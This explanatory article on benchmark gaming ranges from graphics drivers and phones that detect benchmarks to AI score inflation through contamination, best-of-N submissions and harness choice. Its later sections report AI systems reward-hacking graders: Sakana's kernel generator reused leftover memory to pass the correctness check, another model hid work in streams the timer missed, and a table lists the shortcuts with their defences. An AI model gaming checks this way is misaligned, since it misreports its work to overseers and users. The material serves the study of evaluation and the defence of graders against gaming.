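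To measure the effect, Futuremark made trivial changes to the code. Swapping two registers in a shader was enough in most cases. This changes neither the work nor the result, just like exchanging the names x and y throughout a calculation. A GeForce FX 5900 Ultra scored 5,806 with the original code and 4,679 with the altered code.

The score fell 19.4 percent, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark called this a 24.1 percent drop, but that figure is how far the detection had raised the score above its proper level.

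The same change lowered the score of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro by 1.9 percent, which was less than the 3 percent that Futuremark allowed for measurement error. But nearly all of the drop came from one scene, where the result changed by 8.2 percent, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver was detecting that scene too.

Futuremark had its own interests in the dispute, because its business depended on people trusting its scores and Nvidia had recently left its paid programme. Futuremark denied that it was taking revenge. Reviewers could check its main result by repeating the comparison themselves, because Futuremark released the altered version. The argument over the word "cheating" ended in June 2003 with a joint statement in which Futuremark called Nvidia's driver design an application-specific optimisation and not a cheat.

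Renaming a game or altering a shader can reveal that a driver recognizes specific software, but Futuremark argued that games are harder to audit. Few game developers will show outsiders their source code, and a driver could detect a game's built-in speed test and run only that test faster, leaving ordinary play unchanged.

### Phones that recognised benchmark apps

In July 2013 a member of the Beyond3D forum reported that Samsung's Galaxy S 4 ran its graphics processor faster in certain benchmarks than in games. Klug and Shimpi (2013) checked this in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* by reading the clock speed of the international model while different apps ran. The graphics processor ran at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games, but at 532 MHz in AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1.

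GLBenchmark had a newer version under a different name, GFXBench 2.7, which Samsung's software did not favour, so they could compare the two without renaming anything. The benchmark's maker confirmed that the low-level tests were the same in both. The result was 43.2 million triangles a second in the older version, 14 percent higher than the 37.9 million in the newer one.

Klug and Shimpi also looked inside the Samsung app that controlled the clock speeds. They found the names of several benchmarks and the text "BenchmarkBooster". Such a list is about the most direct evidence an outsider can get, but it is not a complete record of what a phone does. GLBenchmark 2.5.1 also ran at the higher speed, although they could not find its name in the app.

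That October Ron Amadeo of Ars Technica noticed that Samsung's new Galaxy Note 3 scored much higher than LG's G2, which had the same processor at the same speed. In an article reproduced by MacSurfer, he describes how he rebuilt Geekbench 3 as "Stealthbench", changing only its internal package name. Geekbench scored 20 percent higher than Stealthbench in the test that used all processor cores. The difference for Linpack was about 50 percent. He then decompiled the file responsible for the higher scores and found a list of 26 package names, all of them benchmarks, including several of Samsung's own.

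Samsung had said that the Galaxy S 4 also gave the higher graphics speed to apps such as its camera and web browser. Amadeo's list makes that defense hard to use for the Note 3. Heat and battery life may be good reasons to limit a phone's speed, but they apply to benchmarks as much as to other apps.

*They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) lists 13 phones and tablets. Eight of them, made by Samsung, HTC, LG and Asus, raised their processor speed for at least one benchmark. Most of the measured gains were up to 5 percent in processor tests and under about 10 percent in graphics tests. Amadeo's larger figures for the Note 3 come from different benchmarks, and a phone that reaches full speed a moment earlier gains most in tests made up of many short tasks.

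A manufacturer may recognise a program for reasons other than raising its score. Klug and Shimpi recalled that graphics card makers had lowered the clock speed for FurMark, a stress test that draws as much power as possible, partly to protect cards from damage.

Primate Labs built a "boost detector" into Geekbench 3 and analysed thousands of the reports it sent back. Primate Labs' *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) names five Samsung and five Sony devices whose results the company removed from its chart. Samsung dropped the boost in its next version of Android.

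In September 2018, *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour* (Frumusanu and Cutress, 2018) reported that the practice had returned in several Huawei phones. Two days later UL, which had taken over Futuremark, published its own tests, in which phones scored up to 47 percent higher on the public version of 3DMark than on a private copy that manufacturers could not obtain (UL, 2018). UL removed four models from its rankings. Huawei promised to let users switch on the fast mode themselves, which UL's rules allow as long as the mode is off by default.

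In April 2026 UL also removed Nubia's REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones. The YouTuber Saityo had drawn attention to their results the month before, according to UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026). Briel's *RedMagic 11 Pro caught benchmark cheating* reports that the phones' scores differed by up to 24 percent between the public and the renamed 3DMark, and that their surface reached more than 50 °C. Nubia argued that benchmarks indicate a phone's potential under "controlled, high-load conditions", according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026). A benchmark could measure that, but then every phone in the ranking should run in its fastest mode, and buyers should know that it does.

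In 2013, Shimpi and Klug expected manufacturers to switch from detecting benchmarks by name to detecting them by their code or behaviour, which renaming would not prevent. Altering the code itself, as Futuremark did, is the better defence, though it takes more work.

### Intel's tool and Geekbench

In March 2026 Intel released the Binary Optimization Tool with two new desktop processors. The tool rewrites a finished program's instructions when the program runs, without needing the source code. Intel studies selected programs in its laboratories and prepares the changes in advance, according to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*. At first the tool supported a short list of games and only one other program, Geekbench 6.

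Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) reported gains of up to 40 percent on individual tests and up to 8 percent overall. Because the company could not tell which results used the tool, it attached a warning to every result from a processor that supported the tool, even if the user had never switched it on.

Primate Labs then examined what the tool did. Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* gives the figures. On one laptop the overall score rose by 5.5 percent. Several tests did not change at all, but one that processes high-contrast photographs became 28.5 percent faster. Counting the instructions over 100 runs of that test showed why:

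| Type of instruction | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one value at a time | 220 billion | 84.6 billion |
| SIMD, several values at a time | 1.25 billion | 18.3 billion |

The tool had converted much of the test to SIMD, which is a legitimate technique and well suited to photographs. But the tool also calculated a checksum, a number that changes if anyone alters the program file, and it did not speed up the next release, Geekbench 6.7. This suggests that Intel had prepared its changes for particular versions of the file. A photo editor with the same loop would run no faster unless Intel added it to the list.

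HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* says that Intel openly told reviewers about the tool and left it off by default. The dispute is therefore about what a Geekbench score should represent. Primate Labs complained that the tool led to "measuring peak rather than typical performance". That objection is correct for a buyer who wants to know how fast programs not on the tool's list will run, and the score without the tool is the better guide for that purpose.

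SPEC's rule on benchmark specials does not apply to Geekbench. If it did, recognition by checksum would seem to match Test A. Gains in independent games could satisfy Test B if they came from the same method, and SPEC's committee would then have to weigh its subjective indicators.

Since version 6.7, released in April, Geekbench has detected Intel's tool and marked results obtained with it as invalid (Primate Labs, *Geekbench 6.7*, 2026). In June Intel added support for seven more games, for which it reports an average gain of 12 percent (Roach, *Intel expands new game-boosting iBOT software with seven more games*, 2026). The tool now supports 19 games (Silva, *Intel expands Binary Optimization Tool compatibility list with seven new games*). In July Primate Labs released an entirely new version of the benchmark, Geekbench 7 (Khullar, *Geekbench 7 introduces biggest overhaul yet*, 2026). If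 Intel's tool still relies on checksums, Intel would have to prepare it for that version separately.

### Who found the cases, and how long it took

Outsiders did most of the detecting, and several of them had something to gain from it:

| Case | Who found it | Time in use before disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's faulty eqntott code | Motorola, a competitor | About four months |
| Nvidia's 3DMark03 drivers | Members of Futuremark's programme, ExtremeTech and Beyond3D | At most nine days for driver 44.03, and about three months for any earlier one |
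| Phones that boosted benchmarks | A forum member, then AnandTech and Ars Technica | Up to about two years |
| Intel's xalancbmk optimisation | Not public; SPEC made the ruling | Up to about two years |
| Intel's Binary Optimization Tool | Intel disclosed it | None |

Andrei Frumusanu, the forum member who exposed the Galaxy S 4, later joined AnandTech and co-wrote its 2018 report on Huawei. Competitors such as Motorola, as well as Mashey, Click and McCalpin, had the motive and the expertise to study a rival's result closely. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but without it some of these cases might never have been discovered.

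Nvidia's drivers were probably caught so quickly because Futuremark had given its members a tool for viewing parts of the test scenes that a normal run doesn't show, and because the effect was large. The xalancbmk optimisation was much harder to see in a published score. ServeTheHome now puts the number of affected results at more than 2,500, and SPEC attached its note only after Intel had removed the optimisation.

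## How do AI developers come to report inflated scores?

SPEC CPU measures time, but most AI benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds. They consist of questions or tasks, such as answering multiple-choice physics questions or fixing real bugs in open-source software. The software that runs the test, called a harness, gives the model each task and any tools it may use, limits its time and attempts, and collects its answer. A grader then marks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a stored solution or running the repaired program. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right.

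As with SPEC, AI developers mostly test their own products and publish the results. They can raise a score without a similar gain in ability by training on test material, publishing the best of many scores, choosing a favourable test harness, or seeing parts of a test that their rivals can't. Some of this happens by accident, so an inflated score does not prove that anyone meant to inflate it.

### How test questions get into training data

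Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Large language models are trained on trillions of words, many of them from the web. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists three ways that test material gets into training data: web pages that quote the questions, artificial training data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test itself. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions, online discussions, and text collected from other AI models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gives contamination as one reason for abandoning that benchmark, a popular set of software bugs.

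*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how contamination can happen. To train Soofi S, an open model, a German consortium used a dataset of reworded questions from 25 benchmarks. The team meant to include only the training portions, which many benchmarks provide for practice. But GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has no training portion. Its only file is labeled "train" because that is the default on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it. The team's software selected files by label, so it included the test questions, in reworded English and in machine-translated German.

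The team tracked the model's scores during the late stage of training that used this dataset. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent. A sudden jump would have made the developers suspicious, but the rise was gradual, and the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose even more, by 18.3 points. Shortly after the release, outsiders reading the published dataset found GPQA questions in it. The team confirmed the error and withdrew its GPQA scores. It also found test questions from three other benchmarks, on which it had not reported scores.

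The contamination is certain, but nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise would have happened without it. There is no sign that the team intended to cheat, and a team that did would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

### Why filters miss reworded questions

Developers usually try to remove test questions from the training data by searching it for matching text. The filter in *K2-Horizon* looks for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also occur in a benchmark. When it finds one, it extends the match as far as it can and gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a similar check that cuts each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters. The check labels a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of these stretches appear in the training data and "clean" if fewer than 20 percent do.

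Both methods depend on the wording. Consider a simple question and a paraphrase of it:

- A train leaves the station at 9:00 and travels at 60 km per hour. How far has it gone by 11:30?
- If a train sets off at 9:00 and covers 60 km every hour, what distance has it covered by 11:30?

The longest run of words the two versions share is "at 9:00 and", so an eight-token search finds no match. A German translation would share little more than the numbers. But a model that has learned the second version and its answer, 150 km, has a good chance of getting the first one right.

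*K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its filter misses paraphrased or translated questions. According to *CleanScore* (2026), Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), matched the scores of far larger models after training on reworded test questions that got past the filters.

After its error, the Soofi team began searching its training data for text that matches its benchmarks, though this search would probably have missed the reworded GPQA questions too. The team also now checks each dataset against the original publication to see which part is the test, which addresses the actual cause of the error.

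To find paraphrases, researchers have to compare meanings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. They searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and had another AI model judge the closest matches. They found texts equivalent to 78 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest tasks, and exact copies of half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported scores.

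Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination is probably accidental. Some of the equivalent texts may not derive from the benchmark, since two people can independently invent much the same programming exercise. They also warn against singling out Olmo 3, whose data they could search only because its developers had published it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues complained in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) that for most models, outsiders have neither the data nor any published figures on overlap.

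### Training on the test and training on similar material

Training on material that resembles a test differs from training on the test itself, because practice questions can teach real skills. An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues helps to separate the two. They used MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries that software generates from a logical outline, and gave Olmo 3 further training on half of the stories, with worked solutions by a stronger model. Then they tested it on both halves and on True Detective, another benchmark of mystery stories.

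| Material for further training | MuSR, half used in training | MuSR, other half | True Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 overall | 66.0 overall | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Reworded versions | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| Loosely similar texts | 65.3 to 68.6 overall | 65.3 to 68.6 overall | 25.1 to 26.7 |

If the model had only memorised answers, its score would have risen on the first half alone. It rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned something about how MuSR's mysteries work. But this did not help it with True Detective. A developer could therefore generate new mysteries in the style of MuSR, train on them, and gain many points without using any test questions. A search for contamination would find nothing wrong, even though the score would have risen far more than the model's general ability to solve mysteries.

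The pattern was different for MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' programming tasks. Training on exact copies of half the tasks raised the score from 46 to 63 percent on that half but only to 49 percent on the other, which looks like memorisation. Training on reworded versions raised both halves to about 54 percent and the HumanEval score from 55 to 67 percent. The reworded tasks seem to have taught the model some programming, though the researchers caution that their MBPP results are noisy. Whether such training counts as gaming depends on whether it also raises scores outside the benchmark.

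An AI model can pick up test questions from the web without any employee knowing, and no one can detect this by reading its parameters. The closest counterpart in SPEC's history is xalancbmk, where Intel's compiler relied on prior knowledge of the program and its data. But a compiler writer has to add such knowledge on purpose, and an engineer can look for it in the compiled code.

### Publishing the best of many scores

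Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

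In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the Arena's website between January and March 2025. They identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. The Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they did not release.

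This inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1,200, and its measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A developer who tests one version gets 1,200 on average. With two versions, the better score is 1,190 only if both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time:

¾ × 1,210 + ¼ × 1,190 = 1,205

The developer has gained 5 points without improving anything. Real measurement errors come in many sizes and roughly follow a bell curve. In that case the expected best of N scores is

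true score + σ × e(N)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores scatter, and e(N) is a number that depends only on N:

| Versions tested (N) | e(N) | Expected best score if σ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,222 |

A σ of 10 corresponds to a margin of error of about ±20 points, typical of the scores Singh and colleagues received for their own models. The first few extra versions bring most of the gain.

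Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the Arena twice without telling the operators. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher of two scores benefits from the measurement error.

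The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

Their disagreement was about σ in the formula. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain from 50 versions implies a σ of about 5, while Singh and colleagues' estimate of a 50-point gain from 20 versions implies about 27. Chance alone would scatter scores based on 3,000 votes by roughly 6 points, so LMArena's estimate seems to assume that the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues assumed that some are better than others, though LMArena complained that they had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

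If the versions differ, the winner is better at attracting votes, and new votes will not remove its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because the Arena helps developers find their best model. But a model that is better at attracting votes may not be better at anything else, and a rival that submits only one version is at a disadvantage.

LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine versions for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and employs several of the study's authors. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. Singh and colleagues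 had asked LMArena to go further by limiting private versions and publishing every score.

The closest SPEC counterpart is flag mining, the permitted search for the best compiler settings. But a program's running time varies little from one run to the next, and SPEC's testers must report their settings, which customers can also use. On the Arena, customers may never get the version that scored highest.

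### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta stated in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" it had optimised for conversation.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The news site The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. LMArena also tested the version that the public could download. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that this version came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is strong evidence that the advertised score overstated the performance of the model users were getting.

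The evidence on intent is more mixed. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta customised the model on purpose but labelled it "Experimental", and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told reporters that it experiments with all kinds of versions. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that it was changing its rules.

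As he was leaving Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. Senior insiders rarely admit this, and his statement is much better evidence of intent than the scores are. However, LeCun was leaving to found his own company, and he did not say how large the effect was.

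Using a different model for each benchmark resembles tuning the compiler separately for each program, as SPEC allows for peak scores. But SPEC labels those scores as peak, so readers know that the settings differ. Readers who see several scores under one AI model's name will assume that one model achieved them all.

### The same model in a different harness

A developer can raise a model's score without changing the model by changing the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of them in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, the programming tool of its developer, Anthropic. The 9.5-point difference is much larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful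 progress between models.

The number of attempts is one of the most powerful choices. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving each task, and the harness counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The expected score is

1 − 0.6^k

which is 40 percent for one attempt, 78 percent for three and 92 percent for five. The gain is this large only if the failures are random. If the model always solves the same 40 percent of the tasks and always fails the others, extra attempts add nothing. Users, for their part, benefit from extra attempts only if they can tell which one worked. A programmer can often find out by running the code, but someone who asks a medical question usually can't.

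Limits on answer length can matter even more. When Droste and colleagues first tested Soofi S on Minerva-500, a mathematics benchmark, it scored 9.8 percent. Their harness stopped the model at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before it had reached an answer. Without the blank-line rule and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 79.4 percent. In this case, the higher score is the more accurate measure of the model's ability.

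Tools and prompts have smaller but still noticeable effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks from the benchmark tau-bench. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 27 percentage points, or four tasks. Luck explains part of this, since repeating a test could change the result by two tasks. The paper cites an earlier finding that one of tau-bench's official harnesses gave models worked examples that overlapped with the test, so a harness can also cause contamination.

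Computing resources can change a benchmark score even when the model and harness stay the same. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs in which the pass rate depended on the resources allocated to each test and on the random starting values.

AI developers tend to report higher scores for their models than others obtain with open-source harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, compares results for software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77.6 percent in the best open harness and 80.9 percent in Anthropic's test. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro were 74.2 and 76.2 percent. The survey attributes such gaps to better prompts, more computation, and methods for picking the best of several answers.

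If every model gained the same amount, their ranking would stay the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, with higher values for closer agreement. The value was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, though the second figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. Still, on some benchmarks the choice of harness may largely determine which model appears best.

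Readers often can't tell which harness a developer used. In one week of September 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models. In the published scores for agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks on its own, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-6, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was far behind. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026), Marie called this ranking misleading and complained that developers publish very little about their harnesses, prompts and tools.

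None of these gaps proves bad faith. A developer knows how to get the most out of its own model and has good reason to test it with the tool it sells. A customer who uses Claude Code can reasonably look at the 55.4 percent score. The score is misleading if a reader compares it with a rival's score from a weaker harness, or if customers can't use the developer's harness. It can be hard to say where legitimate tuning ends. Reiter (2025), a blogger on AI evaluation, accused OpenAI of gaming SWE-bench Verified after an independent tester got a much lower score for its o1 model, but he also wrote that OpenAI's changes to the test could perhaps be justified.

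Developers have less room for such choices on simple question-and-answer tests. The research organisation Epoch AI ran GPQA on leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most developers' published scores closely matched its own. This is good evidence against widespread misreporting on that benchmark, but it can't rule out contamination. Epoch AI asked the same questions as the developers, so a model that had learned the answers would do well in both tests.

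A harness can raise a model's score without changing the model, just as a compiler can raise a processor's SPEC score. But a SPEC program has to do the same calculation whichever compiler is used, whereas one AI harness may let a model use ten times as much computing on a task as another harness does. SPEC is also open about measuring the compiler along with the hardware, while AI leaderboards usually attribute the score to the model alone.

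### Who gets to see the test

Developers of benchmarks can prevent most contamination by keeping the questions secret. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024, but OpenAI had access to them. In December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a high FrontierMath score, and Epoch AI revealed only after that that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, and by 21 January 2025 Fortune had covered it in Meyer (2025), *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

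Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement, though Epoch AI admitted that the contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying.

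A company with the problems and solutions could train a model on them. It could also use them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust the harness, which would raise the score without any training. Epoch AI said in a comment on the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. That agreement did not cover the other uses, but an OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, later wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

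No public evidence contradicts McAleese or shows that access to the problems raised o3's score, but outsiders could not check either point at the time. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the 50 reserved problems, The Decoder reported.

The dispute ended with Epoch AI promising to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make such agreements public from the start. The 50 reserved problems would let it test models against solutions that no AI developer had seen. But OpenAI receives the problems themselves and could have its own mathematicians solve them. OpenAI also kept ownership of all 300 problems.

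A developer can get privileged access to a benchmark's questions without a special contract. When a visitor to Chatbot Arena asks a question, the company that runs the model receives it, so a company that tests more private versions receives more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with freely available parameters received a combined 29.7 percent.

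To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of material but varied the share that came from the Arena. They then counted how often each version's answers beat those of a comparison model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the time, and the version trained with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the results do not measure how people vote. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the Arena's. The experiment makes it plausible that the data give large companies an advantage on the Arena, but it does not show whether any of them trained on the data for that purpose.

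SPEC's members also have a kind of privileged access, since they see the programs before release. But after release, all compiler writers can study the programs and tune for them, and buyers know this. With FrontierMath, only one competitor had the solutions, and the public did not know this for the first weeks.

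## What happens when the AI system itself games the test?

In the SPEC, graphics driver and phone cases, people at the vendor studied the test and built the shortcut. An AI model can also find a shortcut during a test without anyone at its developer having planned it. Grader exploitation means getting a passing mark from the scoring code without doing the task. Researchers also call it reward hacking because they suspect that models learn it in training, where high scores earn a reward.

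The closest match to SPEC is a test in which AI models write code for graphics processors (GPUs) and a timer decides the score.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

GPUs do most of the calculation in modern AI. They run small programs called kernels, each of which carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Few people can write fast kernels, so several companies have tried to have AI models write them. On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system to do this, called the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs.

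In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) described a system that used language models to write faster kernels. The system prompted several models for versions of a kernel, discarded those that failed a correctness check and timed the rest. It then showed the models up to five correct versions, from slowest to fastest, and prompted them for better ones. The researchers tested the system on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a software library for AI. KernelBench divides PyTorch's time by the new kernel's time to get a speedup, much as SPEC calculates a SPECratio. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, and its median speedup on those tasks was 1.52. For a few operations, the paper reported speedups of 50 or more.

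Within four days, outsiders had found that some results were false. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. Sakana admitted in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

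Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers, describes how such an exploit works:

1. The grader runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory.
2. The new kernel requests space for its own answer and gets the same stretch of memory, with the old contents still in it.
3. The kernel does nothing.
4. The grader reads that stretch of memory, finds the correct answer and passes the kernel.

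If PyTorch takes 1 millisecond and the empty kernel takes 0.01 milliseconds, the grader reports a speedup of 100. Running the new kernel before the PyTorch version prevents this particular exploit, because the answer is not in memory yet.

This could have happened without anyone at Sakana intending it. A kernel that skips the work is faster than any kernel that does it, so a search that keeps the fastest code that passes the check will keep a kernel that skips the work and still passes, once it finds one. Intel's faulty eqntott code also ran faster by skipping necessary work and still passed the output check.

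A very large speedup can also be real. One of Sakana's examples was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has only zeros outside its diagonal. The general method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. If one matrix is diagonal, each row of the other only has to be multiplied by one number from the diagonal, which takes n² multiplications in total. A kernel that uses this fact can be far faster than a PyTorch version that doesn't, and still be correct for every input, but most of the speedup then comes from how slow the PyTorch version is.

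Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and put the gain closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x. The company's follow-up supports his estimate. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49x when tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded. Some of the fake speedups had been between 50x and 120x.

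### What later kernel benchmarks changed

Models could still game the test after one gap was closed. In July 2025, *CUDA-L1* reported a different exploit that a model had discovered during training. A GPU can work through several queues of commands, called streams. The model's code opened extra streams, so the timer missed part of the work. KernelBench measured an 18-fold speedup, although the calculation took as long as before.

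Stanford's lab responded with larger tasks, more varied random inputs and a check against the physical limits of the hardware. To multiply two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a processor needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the usual number format, so the calculation takes at least

137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

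Moving the three matrices between memory and the processor takes at least about 0.03 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the computation, so the longer of the two times is the minimum runtime. If a kernel seems to finish sooner, something is wrong with the measurement or the kernel.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built this limit into the score of a new Nvidia benchmark with 235 tasks. If T is the kernel's time, L the physical limit and B the time of an already optimised baseline, the score is

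S = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it reaches the limit. A SPECratio has no such ceiling, so an official result could include a ratio of 7,860 on libquantum without being obviously impossible.

A time below the limit is a reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating. The limit depends on the size of the data, not its values. One flawed type of KernelBench task, for example, took the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive fractions that add up to 1. The mean is therefore always 1/n, and a kernel can return it without reading the input. This shortcut is correct for all inputs, much like a compiler's removal of dead code, and the flaw is in the task.

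While Nvidia's researchers were using AI agents to produce the baselines, the checks flagged 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. Lin and colleagues list the main shortcuts and their defences, including these:

| Shortcut | Defence |
|---|---|
| Save the answer from an earlier run and return it again | Copy the inputs to new memory addresses before each run |
| Move work to a stream or thread that the timer misses | Forbid extra streams and count the threads |
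| Put off the calculation until the grader compares answers | Accept only ordinary, finished outputs |
| Replace the timing function | Check that the function is still the original |
| Calculate with less precise numbers | Allow smaller errors |

Some defences, such as the ban on extra streams, also exclude legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues considered this ban acceptable because the large calculations in language models rarely benefit from extra streams.

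*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) follows SPEC's response to matrix300 by testing the kernel inside a complete program. The grader installs the kernel in a working AI framework, times all work on every stream and thread, and checks whether the AI model running there still gives accurate answers. A kernel that returns old results makes those answers wrong. SPEC's experience suggests that this will make exploitation harder without ending it. Stanford's lab found that new exploits emerged whenever it patched known ones, and it still recommends that people inspect any high-scoring code.

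### How often do models exploit graders?

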